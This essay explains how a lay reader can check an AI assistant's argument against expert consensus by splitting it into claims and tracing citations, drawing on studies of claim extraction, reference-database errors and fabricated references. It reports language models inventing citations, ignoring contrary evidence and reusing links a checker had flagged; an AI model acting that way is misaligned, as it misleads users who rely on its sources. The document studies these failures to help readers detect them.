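# Tracing an AI's case against expert consensus back to evidence that can be checked

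## Why a reader would trace an AI's disagreement with experts

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about medicine, nutrition, climate and many other subjects that most people cannot judge for themselves. Their answers usually match the *expert consensus*, the view of most qualified specialists, as stated in reviews, in surveys or by official bodies. Occasionally they do not, as in a 2025 paper disputing human-caused global warming, with xAI's chatbot Grok 3 as lead author. A *dissenting case* is an AI system's whole argument that an expert consensus is wrong, including its evidence. One way to deal with such a case is *tracing*, in which the reader splits it into separate statements and follows each one back through its citations to the *primary evidence*. This is the original study, record, dataset, calculation or proof, rather than someone's report of it.

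Suppose every guideline recommends a drug, D. A patient who takes D asks an AI assistant about it, and the assistant argues that D does not reduce deaths. Its case contains 40 claims. Thirty cite papers, six cite registry or data entries, and four rest on analyses that the assistant ran itself. The patient is the *auditor*, the person who checks the case. She has no medical training, so she cannot tell whether the guideline committees or the assistant got it right.

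### Deferring to the experts, or trusting the machine

The simplest rule for her is to side with the guidelines whatever the assistant says, and most of the time this is a good rule. Specialists have read more than she has and have spent years arguing with each other, and the reference works they keep can be fairly accurate. The curators of BindingDB, a public database of how strongly small molecules bind to proteins, wrote in *BindingDB in 2024* that they receive fewer than ten error reports a year. That figure is a minimum for the number of errors, since unnoticed errors go unreported, and the curators concede that mistakes in the original articles are hard for them to find.

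A reader who always defers to experts will be wrong wherever the experts are wrong, and no evidence could change that. Agreement among references can also hide an error. *A GC-MS Database of Nitrogen-Rich Volatile Compounds* examines the largest library of retention indices, numbers that help identify a compound by how long it takes to pass through a gas chromatograph. The paper reports that many of the values for nitrogen-containing compounds are wrong, up to 10%. Even several matching entries for one compound offered little protection, because later researchers had used the earlier published values to identify their samples and so repeated the mistake.

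Sometimes there is no single expert answer to defer to. Chemical Processing's *Double Check Your Physical Properties Data* compares three major references on 73 common chemicals. The boiling points differed for more than half of the chemicals, by enough to affect engineering calculations.

Individual papers contain plenty of mistakes as well. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per published AI paper, a little over half of them mathematical. The checker may have miscounted, and a wrong formula need not overturn the paper it appears in, much less a consensus that rests on hundreds of papers. These figures show that expert sources contain errors that somebody could find by looking, but they don't measure how often drug guidelines are wrong.

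An AI assistant could plausibly find evidence that experts have missed. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes AI agents that draw on a "long tail" of findings buried in papers. This is a developer's account of its own kind of product, but it is hard to dispute that guideline committees can't read everything.

Language models still make errors in chemistry. For *Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Cosmetic Chemistry* (2026), researchers asked language models for the boiling points of five cosmetic ingredients by the Joback method, a fixed procedure that adds up a contribution from each group of atoms in the molecule. The large frontier models had as much trouble as the small ones. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), four models made a total of 248 errors about compounds and materials. The weakest, Qwen3-235B, made 131 and GPT-5.5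 made 18, so a better model helps. But the errors clustered on little-known compounds, where a reader is least likely to notice them.

The patient also can't get far by cross-examining the assistant. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes chatbots that often keep to their position when shown contrary evidence. It also cites work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and others, who found that a model can get the intermediate steps right and the answer wrong, or vice versa. A fluent chain of reasoning is therefore weak evidence for its conclusion, and the patient needs something outside the conversation to check it against.

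The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists disagreeing with experts as one way that truth-seeking can take courage. A rule like that allows an AI to make a case against expert consensus, but it doesn't give the reader a way to tell a good case from a bad one.

Some made-up numbers show how much it would help to have a way to tell good cases from bad ones. Suppose experts agree on the answers to 1,000 questions and are wrong on 50. An assistant writes convincing cases against 30 of the 50 wrong answers and equally convincing cases against 95 of the 950 right ones. A reader who believes all 125 cases is wrong about 95 of them, while a reader who always defers to the experts misses all 30 real errors. Now suppose the reader can check each case, and 90 of the 95 bad cases and 5 of the 30 good ones fail the check. Of the 30 cases that pass, 25 are correct.

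The benefit of tracing an AI's case against expert consensus depends entirely on the assumption that wrong cases fail the check far more often than right ones. If a wrong case can pass as easily as a right one, the reader has wasted her time.

### From the conclusion down to the data

The auditor checks the case one *claim* at a time. A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that can be checked separately. An *essential claim* is one the conclusion doesn't follow without. Suppose one of the assistant's 30 claims based on papers concerns the largest trial of D. Several steps connect the patients in that trial to the conclusion, and each can go wrong in a different way.

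| Link | In the drug D case | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | D does not reduce deaths | The claims are true, but the conclusion does not follow from them |
| Claim | In the largest trial, as many patients died on D as on placebo | The trial found something else |
| Citation | A journal article, by author, title and year | No such article exists |
| Source | The article itself | The article is real but does not contain the result |
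| Data | The record of who took D and who died | The record is wrong, or the article misreports it |

A *fabricated citation* refers to a work that does not exist. Language models are notorious for producing these. A *misread citation* refers to a real work that does not say what the case attributes to it. Both errors predate chatbots. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) lists fabricated references and misrepresented content among the errors in academic literature, along with wrong page numbers and citations of retracted articles. When a citation is sound, the source *supports* the claim, meaning a careful reader of the source would accept that it states or implies the claim.

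The assistant did four of the analyses itself. These need a different check because there is no outside author to consult. The auditor can attempt a *rerun*, which means repeating the analysis with the same data and code to see whether the result is the same.

A *warrant* is the reason a piece of evidence supports a conclusion, and no link in the table contains one. For example, equal numbers of deaths in a trial count against D only if the trial was large enough to reveal a difference and the patients took the drug. The assistant may never state the warrant, and the patient may not know to ask for it.

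Primary evidence is not always reliable either. *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery* (2026) examines 83 papers on gel electrolytes and reports 9 in which the text and the figure disagree about the measured conductivity. In one paper it describes, the text gives a value for 25 °C, but the plot shows the same value closer to 30 °C. An auditor who traced a claim to that paper would still have to decide whether to trust the text or the plot.

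### The boiling points

Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, was using an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, the model's predictions consistently differed from values in a widely used reference database that goes back more than 75 years. Pios first assumed that the model was wrong, but when he checked the original literature by hand, he found that the errors were in the database. The comparison also revealed a typo in an older paper and inaccurate measurements from century-old studies that had been copied into modern reference works.

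The disagreement alone did not show whether the AI or the experts were right. *Computational chemistry methods based on MNDO and tools for improving their accuracy* explains, for a related family of methods, that a large gap between a calculated value and a reference value points to a fault in either the method or the reference. A reader can decide between them by checking the paper that originally reported the reference value. If a database cites that paper for a boiling point but gives a different number, someone copied it wrongly, and anyone who can read both can see the error. An inaccurate measurement is harder to detect because the database may match its source exactly.

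A lay reader can take only so much from this story, because Pios's model produced numbers without citations or an argument, and a trained chemist did all of the tracing. The news agency also didn't name the database or any of the molecules, so nobody could repeat the trace from its account.

Similar work is easier to inspect. Zhang, Evans and Yang (2011), in *Corrected values for boiling points and enthalpies of vaporization of elements*, used neural networks to find suspect values in handbooks, then compared the data with the original literature. Their earlier work with the method had revealed variations of 10% to 900% in tables of the elements' properties. Qu, Kearsley and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Convolutional Neural Network Applied to the Prediction of Normal Boiling Point*, trained a model that predicted boiling points to within 6 K and found that it also identified errors in its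 training data.

An AI system can be right that the experts' number is wrong without having the right number itself. *Materials data validation and imputation with an artificial neural network* (2018) compared a network's predictions with a commercial materials database, which listed the melting point of wrought iron as 1,973 K. The network predicted 1,760 K, a gap of 37 standard deviations, and a primary source gave 1,808 K. The network had correctly identified a bad entry, but its own figure was still 48 K too low, about eight standard deviations by the same measure. The paper put the share of erroneous entries in the database at 0.3%. When errors are that rare, such disagreements should seldom be settled in the machine's favour unless the machine is excellent.

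Some disagreements can be traced to their source quickly. *The Advantage of Automatic Peer-Reviewing of 13C-NMR Reference Data Using the CSEARCH-Protocol* describes a prediction that conflicted with a value of 32.2 in one paper's table. The experimental part of the same paper gave 132.2, so someone had left a digit out of the table. An error for uric acid in *Exploring the octanol–water partition coefficient dataset using deep learning techniques* took slightly more chemical knowledge to explain. A dataset listed its log P, which measures how a substance divides between octanol and water, as −2.17. That was a real value, but for the ion, and the researchers replaced it with 0.18.

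Tracing a claim to its sources does not always settle the disagreement. *Predicting Aqueous Solubility of Organic Molecules Using Deep Learning Models* (2021) includes a molecule with two published values for the logarithm of its solubility, −1.44 and −4.54, a more than thousandfold difference in solubility. The database listed the first value, but the model's prediction was closer to the second. Following the citations leads the auditor to two papers that contradict each other, and choosing between them requires knowing how each group made its measurement.

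### The argument for tracing

The argument that a reader should trace a dissenting case, and should give weight to the result, has four premises.

1. The auditor can break the case into claims without loss.
2. A non-expert can check each claim.
3. The evidence in the case fairly represents the evidence there is.
4. The conclusion follows from the claims.

Therefore a reader whose checks succeed has reason to take the dissent seriously.

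Most of this takes little work when the error is a miscopied boiling point. The case is a single claim about a single number, so breaking it up loses nothing, and once a reader sees that the paper and the database disagree, the conclusion follows almost immediately. Only the second premise needed support, which Pios's training provided.

Drug D is different because its forty claims may depend on each other in ways that a list does not show, and the patient may be unable to check them one by one. Still, there is some evidence that checking a machine's reading against the page is well worth the time. In *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025), a system called ChemEAGLE extracted data from graphics in chemistry papers with 81.7% accuracy on its own. When people reviewed every output, accuracy rose to 99.35%, slightly above the 98.42% that people reached by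 doing the whole job by hand, and the review took about ten minutes per graphic instead of 34. But some of the corrections concerned the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms, which a layperson is not equipped to check.

A diligent auditor is most likely to overlook the third premise, because every check she makes starts from evidence that the assistant chose. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a version of this problem in materials science. When a model searches for the material with the highest predicted value of some property, the search favors erroneous data, since a wrong entry can look better than any true one. An assistant that searches the literature for evidence against D may do the same. A trial that lost track of half its patients could look like the best evidence it found. The citation would be genuine, and the assistant would have reported the article accurately.

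The argument's conclusion is deliberately weak. "Reason to take the dissent seriously" might mean that the patient asks her doctor to respond to the case. It does not mean that she stops taking D. Even this weak conclusion requires all four premises, but showing that the case fails requires far less. If one essential claim rests on an article that does not exist, the case as the assistant made it fails, and she can know that without having a view on what the other studies of D found.

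## Breaking an argument into claims that can be checked one by one

The patient may be able to judge the assistant's case against D piece by piece, even though she can't judge it as a whole. The first premise of the argument for tracing is that she can break the case into claims without loss. Researchers who check AI-written text have made a similar assumption since 2023, when Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore. Their method splits a biography written by a language model into short factual statements and compares each one with Wikipedia. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues call this approach *decompose-then-verify* and describe it as the dominant way to check long answers from language models (*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, 2026).

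Splitting an argument into single claims helps because a sentence can be partly right. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had two AI models grade the same material for accuracy. The graders agreed on 89% to 92% of single claims but on only 82% to 85% of whole sentences. In biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were, presumably because one false detail makes the whole sentence incorrect.

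A reader who doesn't split a text into separate claims can miss most of its errors. Magomere and colleagues tested a program called DyDecomp that left answers almost whole, with fewer than two pieces each. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, checks based on those pieces correctly classified 94% of the answers supported by the evidence, but only 8% of the unsupported ones.

### A paragraph split badly

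Suppose one paragraph of the assistant's case reads as follows.

> D has been a disappointment. In patients over 70, the largest trial found as many deaths after two years on D as on placebo. D may also damage the kidneys, which would explain why the benefit in earlier trials disappeared.

A careless reader might get six claims out of it:

1. D is a disappointment.
2. Somebody has run a trial of D.
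3. As many patients died on D as on placebo.
4. D damages the kidneys.
5. Earlier trials of D found a benefit.
6. The benefit disappeared.

Claim 1 is an opinion, and claim 2 is true of nearly every drug on the market. Claim 3 omits the words "in patients over 70", so it seems to cover everyone who takes D. If the patient is 50, those words matter more to her than the rest of the sentence. Claim 4 changes "may" to "does", which turns a possible harm into an established one. The list also omits the assistant's explanation that kidney damage cancelled out the benefit.

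A sentence *entails* a claim if the claim must be true whenever the sentence is. Checking for entailment catches the errors in claims 3 and 4, because the original sentence could be true even if either claim were false. Deaths could be equal among patients over 70 and lower on D among younger ones, and a drug that may damage the kidneys may turn out not to.

The patient can't find the missing explanation by asking the same question, because there is no claim to ask it about. To find that gap, the patient has to go back to the paragraph and look for what the list leaves out.

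### A better procedure

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a system that uses a language model to split answers into claims in stages. Claimify is designed for automated fact-checking, but a patient person can follow the same stages by hand.

Claimify starts by selecting the sentences that somebody could verify, so it would drop "D has been a disappointment" at this stage. Two older methods, DnD and SAFE, had no instructions for unverifiable sentences, and they extracted "claims" from more than 93% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as containing none. A third method, VeriScore, almost never made that mistake, but it was too strict and passed over about a third of the sentences that did contain factual claims. Claimify did better on balance, skipping 88% of the sentences without claims and finding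 94% of those with them.

The human annotators didn't find the choice obvious either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final one, even though all three knew the field of language processing. So the patient should expect to hesitate over some sentences. She should also set aside opinions such as "D has been a disappointment" rather than delete them, because the argument may depend on them even though a fact-checker can't look them up.

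The next step is to resolve ambiguity. Sometimes it's unclear what a word refers to, as with "the benefit" in the last sentence about D, which could mean fewer deaths or fewer heart attacks. Sometimes the grammar allows two readings. "In patients over 70, the largest trial found" might describe a trial that enrolled only people over 70, or one age group within a trial of all adults. Claimify resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the right reading, given the question and the surrounding text. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

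That is a reasonable policy for a program that checks thousands of sentences and would do more harm by misrepresenting one than by skipping it. It would work poorly for the patient because she would lose the assistant's main piece of evidence. She can instead ask the assistant what it meant and hold it to the answer. Suppose it replies that the trial enrolled only people over 70 and that "benefit" meant fewer deaths.

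Next, the patient has to decide how finely to split the sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that there is no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but it could be divided further, down to "California exists". Magomere and colleagues found that a prompt based on FActScore produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, some as trivial as the statement that a date is a date. With the same language model, the VeriScore prompt produced 8.3. Checks based on the shorter lists were more accurate, scoring 69.8 out of 100 compared with 65.5. The patient could reasonably stop when a single check could settle each claim.

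Splitting also breaks the links between statements. In the method that Magomere and colleagues propose, the model first lists the relations in a sentence, such as cause, time, comparison, negation and who said what. It then splits the sentence into claims that have to preserve those relations. In the paragraph about D, the relation at risk is "which would explain why".

Each claim then needs enough context to make sense by itself. Claimify puts words that it has inferred in square brackets, so that a reader can see which parts of the claim were not in the original sentence. This is a useful habit, since an inferred word is more likely to be wrong. The patient's new list might look like this:

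1. The trial that the assistant cites is the largest trial of D.
2. That trial enrolled only patients over 70 [according to the assistant's reply].
3. In the largest trial of D [which enrolled only patients over 70], as many patients had died after two years on D as on placebo.
4. D may damage the kidneys.
5. Earlier trials of D found fewer deaths [the "benefit"] on D than on placebo.
6. Kidney damage from D would explain why the largest trial found no such benefit.

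This list also has six claims, but a reader could check most of them, and it includes the explanation that the careless list left out. Keeping "may" in claim 4 also exposes a weakness in the assistant's reasoning. Hardly any evidence could rule out that a drug may damage the kidneys, but claim 6 depends on D actually damaging them. The careless list hid this gap by making claim 4 stronger than anything the assistant had written.

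Finally, the patient attaches a source to each claim, citing the specific passage where she can, because a reader could spend an hour searching a whole journal article for one number. *SciTrue* (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026) describes a system that gives, for each claim, the relevant sentence in the article, the surrounding paragraph and the conditions that limit the evidence. The system also labels the sentence as a main finding or only background. At this step, the patient would notice if the evidence for kidney damage came from mice.

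Tan and colleagues compared SciTrue with two search assistants, GPT-4o-search-preview and Perplexity Sonar Pro, on 60 scientific claims. Human annotators judged that SciTrue handled context and assumptions correctly 95% of the time, compared with 55% and 51% for the assistants. SciTrue's developers ran the comparison themselves, and newer assistants may do better. Still, the results suggest that a patient who asks an ordinary chatbot for sources shouldn't expect it to mention the conditions under which their findings hold.

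### How much context a claim needs

A short claim is easy to check, but outside its original paragraph it may no longer mean the same thing. Each phrase of context that the patient restores brings the claim closer to its original meaning but also gives her one more thing to verify. If she restored all the context, each claim would contain the whole case.

Metropolitansky and Larson propose a way to decide which context matters, since how complete a claim sounds is a poor guide to whether something is missing. In their example, John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well alone, but a fact-checker might find Smith opposing regulation in healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was true. The claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and so helped Bush become president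 looks incomplete, but any search would lead to the right court.

Their test compares the claim as extracted, *C*, with a version that includes all the context from the original text, *C*max. A program searches for evidence on each version separately and gives each a verdict. The missing context matters if the two verdicts differ.

In the drug D case, let the short claim *C* be "as many patients died on D as on placebo", and let the full claim *C*max also specify the largest trial, the age group and the two years. A search on *C* might turn up an earlier trial with fewer deaths on D, and the short claim would fail even though the full one is true. Or it might turn up a small trial in which the deaths happened to be equal, and the short claim would pass even if the largest trial had a quite different result. The second outcome is worse for the patient, because she would mark as verified a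 claim that her assistant had got wrong.

Metropolitansky and Larson ran the test with two search engines on claims that Claimify had extracted from Copilot's answers. The verdicts differed for about 12% of the claims. The short version passed and the full version failed for 6.5% to 7.5% of claims, and the reverse happened for 5%. For another 7% to 8%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one did not support the full one. Their example is "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search could confirm the short version with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

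That leaves about 80% of claims with no such problem, slightly more than with the other methods tested. The figure comes from a single set of 396 answers, and one model, GPT-4o, did the splitting and nearly all of the grading. Some verdicts may also have changed because of an unlucky search rather than a bad claim. The result is still a useful warning because the method was designed to keep context.

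A claim can also be too small to test. Bouchard and colleagues tried turning claims into questions to see whether a model would answer them consistently. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" was hard to turn into a suitable question. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she was also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" already contains the answer. The full sentence, which listed all five professions, produced a question with one correct answer.

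A survey of fact-checking research by Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, shows how much context a claim may need. Fact-checking programs usually replace pronouns and vague names, but this doesn't establish which population, period, measure or version of the data the claim refers to. "Unemployment is falling" can be true for some months and false for others, and later revisions to the figures can change the answer. The patient could check each claim about D for these details. Even her improved list doesn't specify whether "deaths" meant deaths from any cause or only from the disease that D treats, and trials often report both.

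### Sorting the claims by how to check them

Once she has a list, the patient can sort it by the kind of check each claim needs. The following classification has six kinds.

| What the claim states | Example from the drug D case | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A work exists | A journal published a report of the largest trial | Look up the article |
| A work reports a finding | The report gives equal numbers of deaths on D and placebo | Read the passage |
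| A number is in a dataset | The trial registry lists 4,000 participants | Open the entry |
| A calculation gives a result | Combining all the trials shows no difference in deaths | Rerun the calculation |
| One thing follows from another | Kidney damage would explain the missing benefit | Ask for the warrant and examine it |
| Some evidence deserves more weight | The largest trial counts for more than the earlier ones | Compare the studies, probably with a specialist's help |

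One sentence can require several of these checks. Each of the assistant's 30 claims based on papers needs at least two, because the paper has to exist and support the claim.

The assistant's case contains 40 claims that each come with a paper, a data entry or an analysis. It also contains inferences and judgments about which evidence deserves more weight, and these usually have no source because the assistant supplied them itself. A patient who lists the claims by going through the references will therefore miss them, though the conclusion may depend on them more than on any single paper.

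Judgements about importance are also harder to agree on. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) asked veterinary students and practitioners to assess AI answers about animal medicine. Their agreement was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, on whether an excerpt supported a claim, but only 0.46 on how much harm the claim could do if it were wrong. Harm isn't the same as weight of evidence, but assessing either requires an overall judgement rather than finding a fact on a page. If trained people differ this much, the patient shouldn't treat her own view of which trial matters most as something she has checked.

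Kartáč and colleagues weight claims by the harm ratings, so a wrong drug dose lowers an answer's score more than a wrong publication year. If the patient has 40 claims to check and one free evening, she can use the same idea and start with the essential claims.

### How often splitting goes wrong

The measured error rates are low. Bouchard and colleagues had a language model split 15 answers into 410 claims, and two of them checked the claims against the original answers by hand. One claim contained a factual error that wasn't in the answer. Thirteen more were correct but made no sense without the surrounding text, and the model left out three claims.

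Kartáč and colleagues examined 120 segments of veterinary answers, most of them about a sentence long, and found problems in 11. In five, the meaning had shifted slightly, as it would if "may" became "does". Three segments were not fully split, two contained a pronoun or similar word that referred to nothing, and one yielded a claim with no useful information. When the researchers corrected the 11 segments and scored them again, the scores changed by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

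A slight change in one claim's meaning barely affects an average score across many claims, but in the case against D, the changed claim might be the one about the largest trial. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of claims. Metropolitansky and Larson found that the source text entailed 99% of Claimify's claims. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of misstating the original, a list of 40 has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one misstatement. At an error rate of 1 in 410, the chance is about 9%.

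Omissions may be a bigger problem. Metropolitansky and Larson divided sentences into separate pieces of information and found that Claimify's claims covered only 88% of the verifiable pieces. Kartáč and colleagues found no omissions in their 120 segments, and Bouchard and colleagues found very few, so the rate varies with the method and the text.

None of these texts was much like the assistant's case. Bouchard and colleagues used biographies and facts about subjects such as mountains, nerves and chemical elements, where one statement seldom depends on another. The veterinary answers were closer, but they summarised the literature rather than arguing against it. An argument that experts are wrong uses more phrases like "although", "unless" and "which would explain", and splitting the argument into separate claims is most likely to lose the connections these phrases express. So the error rates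 for such arguments are probably higher than these studies suggest.

### What remains of the first premise

These error rates would be less worrying if there were a proof that some way of splitting a claim never changes its truth, but nobody seems to have one. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works on formal methods, which are techniques whose results a computer can verify, such as logical proofs. They searched the literature up to the end of August 2026 and found no accepted criterion under which splitting a claim preserves its truth. They note that this finding describes the works they collected and that such a criterion could still exist. As a start, they suggest stating the property in a logic that works directly on ordinary sentences and testing existing methods against it.

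The patient can still make progress by separating two possible meanings of "without loss". Let *P* be the assistant's paragraph and *c*₁ to *c*ₙ the claims she takes from it.

- *P* entails each of *c*₁ to *c*ₙ. If any claim is false, then *P* contains something false.
- *c*₁ to *c*ₙ together entail *P*. If every claim is true, then *P* is true.

The patient can test whether *P* entails a claim by comparing the claim with the sentence it came from. Nearly all of Claimify's claims passed a test of this kind. It is much harder to establish that the claims together entail *P*, because they don't if the list leaves anything out, even a link such as "which would explain why".

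Even a complete list might not capture everything a reader takes from the paragraph. Kekatos and colleagues discuss an objection by Chan and colleagues that a statement can be logically sound and still mislead, because people infer more from it than it strictly implies. The assistant mentions kidney damage right after deaths, which suggests that the damage is serious. None of the six claims on the improved list includes that suggestion, so all six could be true and the patient could still form a false belief about her kidneys.

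The first premise is therefore too strong. The evidence supports a weaker version, that a careful auditor can extract claims that the case commits the assistant to. The patient can count any false claim among them against the assistant. But even if they are all true, before giving the assistant credit for the whole paragraph she has to reread it beside her list and ask whether it persuaded her of anything she hasn't checked.

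## Citations to works that do not exist

The second premise of the argument for tracing is that a non-expert can check each claim. The easiest check is whether the works the assistant cites exist. The patient can do this without medical training by looking up each work in an index. This check has to come first, because she can't compare a claim with an article that doesn't exist.

If a reader looks up a reference and finds nothing, the work may be invented. The reference may also be *garbled*, meaning that the work is real but the title, journal or some other detail is wrong. Or the assistant may have supplied a *dead link*, the address of a page that used to exist. The citation is fabricated only if the work is invented. A little extra searching will usually show which of these has happened.

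### How a model comes to cite nothing

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or piece of a word. If a reference appeared hundreds of times in the text it learned from, the most likely continuation is the real reference. Suppose the assistant is working from memory and starts a reference for its claim that D may damage the kidneys. A likely surname is that of someone who publishes on kidneys, and a likely title contains "renal outcomes" and the name of the drug. A kidney journal follows, then a recent year, a volume and page numbers. Every part is plausible, but the model never looks up whether the parts belong together.

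In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 branches of computer science, then searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. They found no match for about half of the 331,809 references. The share without a match was 14% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

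Newer models may invent fewer references, but not always. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models in four fields and counted 57% of the references from Claude Haiku 4.5 as invented, compared with 49% for the older Haiku 3.5. Among OpenAI's small models, the share fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini.

The pattern of failures fits the explanation that models write citations from memory. When Xu and colleagues repeated a request, the models tended to return the same real references but different invented ones, and the titles that recurred most often were those of famous papers. Of the references dated 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, a year from which the models had seen few or no papers. All ten models Naser tested did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones. Naser also describes an experiment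 by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders. A case against expert consensus probably relies more than an ordinary answer does on recent and little-known studies, for which these error rates are highest.

Naser put the same questions to the models without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained one. So if the assistant makes its case first and the patient then asks for sources, her request may prompt it to invent them.

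Most assistants can now search the web, which gives them real references to copy. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined answers from eight models with search and two research agents, all commercial. Research agents run many searches and write a long report. Between 3% and 13% of the links in these answers failed to open and did not appear in a large web archive. That is well below most of the rates for models working from memory, though links are not the same as references and the studies tested different models. Xu and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from switching on search, but they used an intermediary service that may not have activated the models' own search tools.

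A model with search can still invent references because it writes them itself, and it can fall back on memory when it finds nothing suitable. Rao and colleagues suspect that research agents also blend the addresses of pages they have read into plausible new ones, although they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm this. Running more searches did not reliably help. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per question and invented 13% of them, while OpenAI's gave 41 and invented 3.5%.

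Giving the model a way to test its links worked better. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that tries each link and looks for an archived copy, and let three models use it before finishing their answers. The share of links that failed fell from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to under 1% for the other two. Their smallest model, GPT-5-nano, ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged. Even a working link shows only that a page exists, and the page may not contain what the assistant attributes to it.

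### Looking up one reference

The patient can start with the title, since journals and years are easy to get slightly wrong. She searches for it in quotation marks in PubMed, a free index of medical research, and in Google Scholar. If nothing appears, she removes the quotation marks and tries the most distinctive words. Xu and colleagues found a conference paper that cited "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", which appears in no index. The two authors named in the citation had presented a paper at the same meeting with a much longer title beginning "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks". The reference was garbled, but someone who stopped after the first search would have concluded that it was invented.

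Next she looks for the authors' own publication lists. A familiar name shouldn't reassure her, because a model is more likely to produce a name that appeared often in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that invented references often name people who don't seem to exist, but that the real researchers they name have published 69% more than those in comparable genuine references.

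Then she opens the contents page for the cited volume and year on the journal's website. This is the most decisive step, because a journal lists everything it has published. Xu and colleagues settled one case by checking the complete proceedings of a 2021 conference and finding that the cited paper wasn't there. The article that cited it appeared in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the citation didn't come from ChatGPT.

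Finally, she looks up the reference's identifier, if it has one. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the article's page, and PubMed gives each of its entries a number. She has to check that the title on the page she reaches matches the title in the reference, because an invented reference can carry the real identifier of another article.

A Google Scholar entry isn't enough by itself to show that a work exists. The service also lists works that appear only in other people's reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. Xu and colleagues describe a case in which several papers had cited an article on detecting tampered computer chips, but the volume and pages didn't match the journal's records and no copy turned up. They acknowledge that such a reference might point to an internal document that outsiders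 can't see.

It is at least as easy to mistake a real work for an invented one. When Xu and colleagues ran an automatic check on 2.2 million references in published papers, it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month looking for them by hand. They found 1,301 of the works, and another 490 references pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were faulty, with 603 untraceable and 136 garbled. Naser had a second model with web search recheck 75 references that his procedure had counted as invented, and it found 8. So the patient should write "not found" beside a reference until she has tried every step.

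She also shouldn't leave the job to a chatbot. Xu and colleagues gave each of their 13 models 100 references, half of them faulty, and asked which were valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, while random guessing would average 50%. The models had search switched on, though again through the intermediary service.

If a link fails, she can paste its address into the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page was real, and she may be able to read it there. About two thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's research agent had archived copies. None of the failed links from four other OpenAI models did, which suggests that those models made the addresses up. But the archive is incomplete, so some pages that Rao and colleagues counted as invented may have existed without being saved.

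### Why the rates differ so much

Invented references have also reached the medical literature that the patient would use for her checks. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited 2.5 million open-access medical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. The rate had risen more than twelvefold since 2023. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

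Overall, that is about one invented reference in 24,000, which is probably too low. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the audit covered only references with a PubMed number and left out the other 23%. An article that doesn't exist has no PubMed entry, so a reference to it would have a number only if a person or program had attached the wrong one. Many invented references were presumably among those left out.

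Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four online collections, trying to match each cited title with a real work. Some references always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, but the share that failed was stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat the increase since then as invented references. By August 2025, this increase had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz and colleagues also used, and 1.91% on SSRN, where social scientists post unpublished papers. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

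This method can't show that any particular reference is invented. It also assumes that nothing except AI made references harder to match after 2022. Zhao and colleagues support that assumption by showing that papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references. They regard their total as a minimum because they counted only errors in the title.

| References or links examined | Share invented |
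|---|---|
| References with a PubMed number in medical papers, 2023 to early 2026 (Lancet audit) | 0.004% |
| References in papers from AI and computer security conferences, 2020 to 2025 (Xu and colleagues) | 0.03% |
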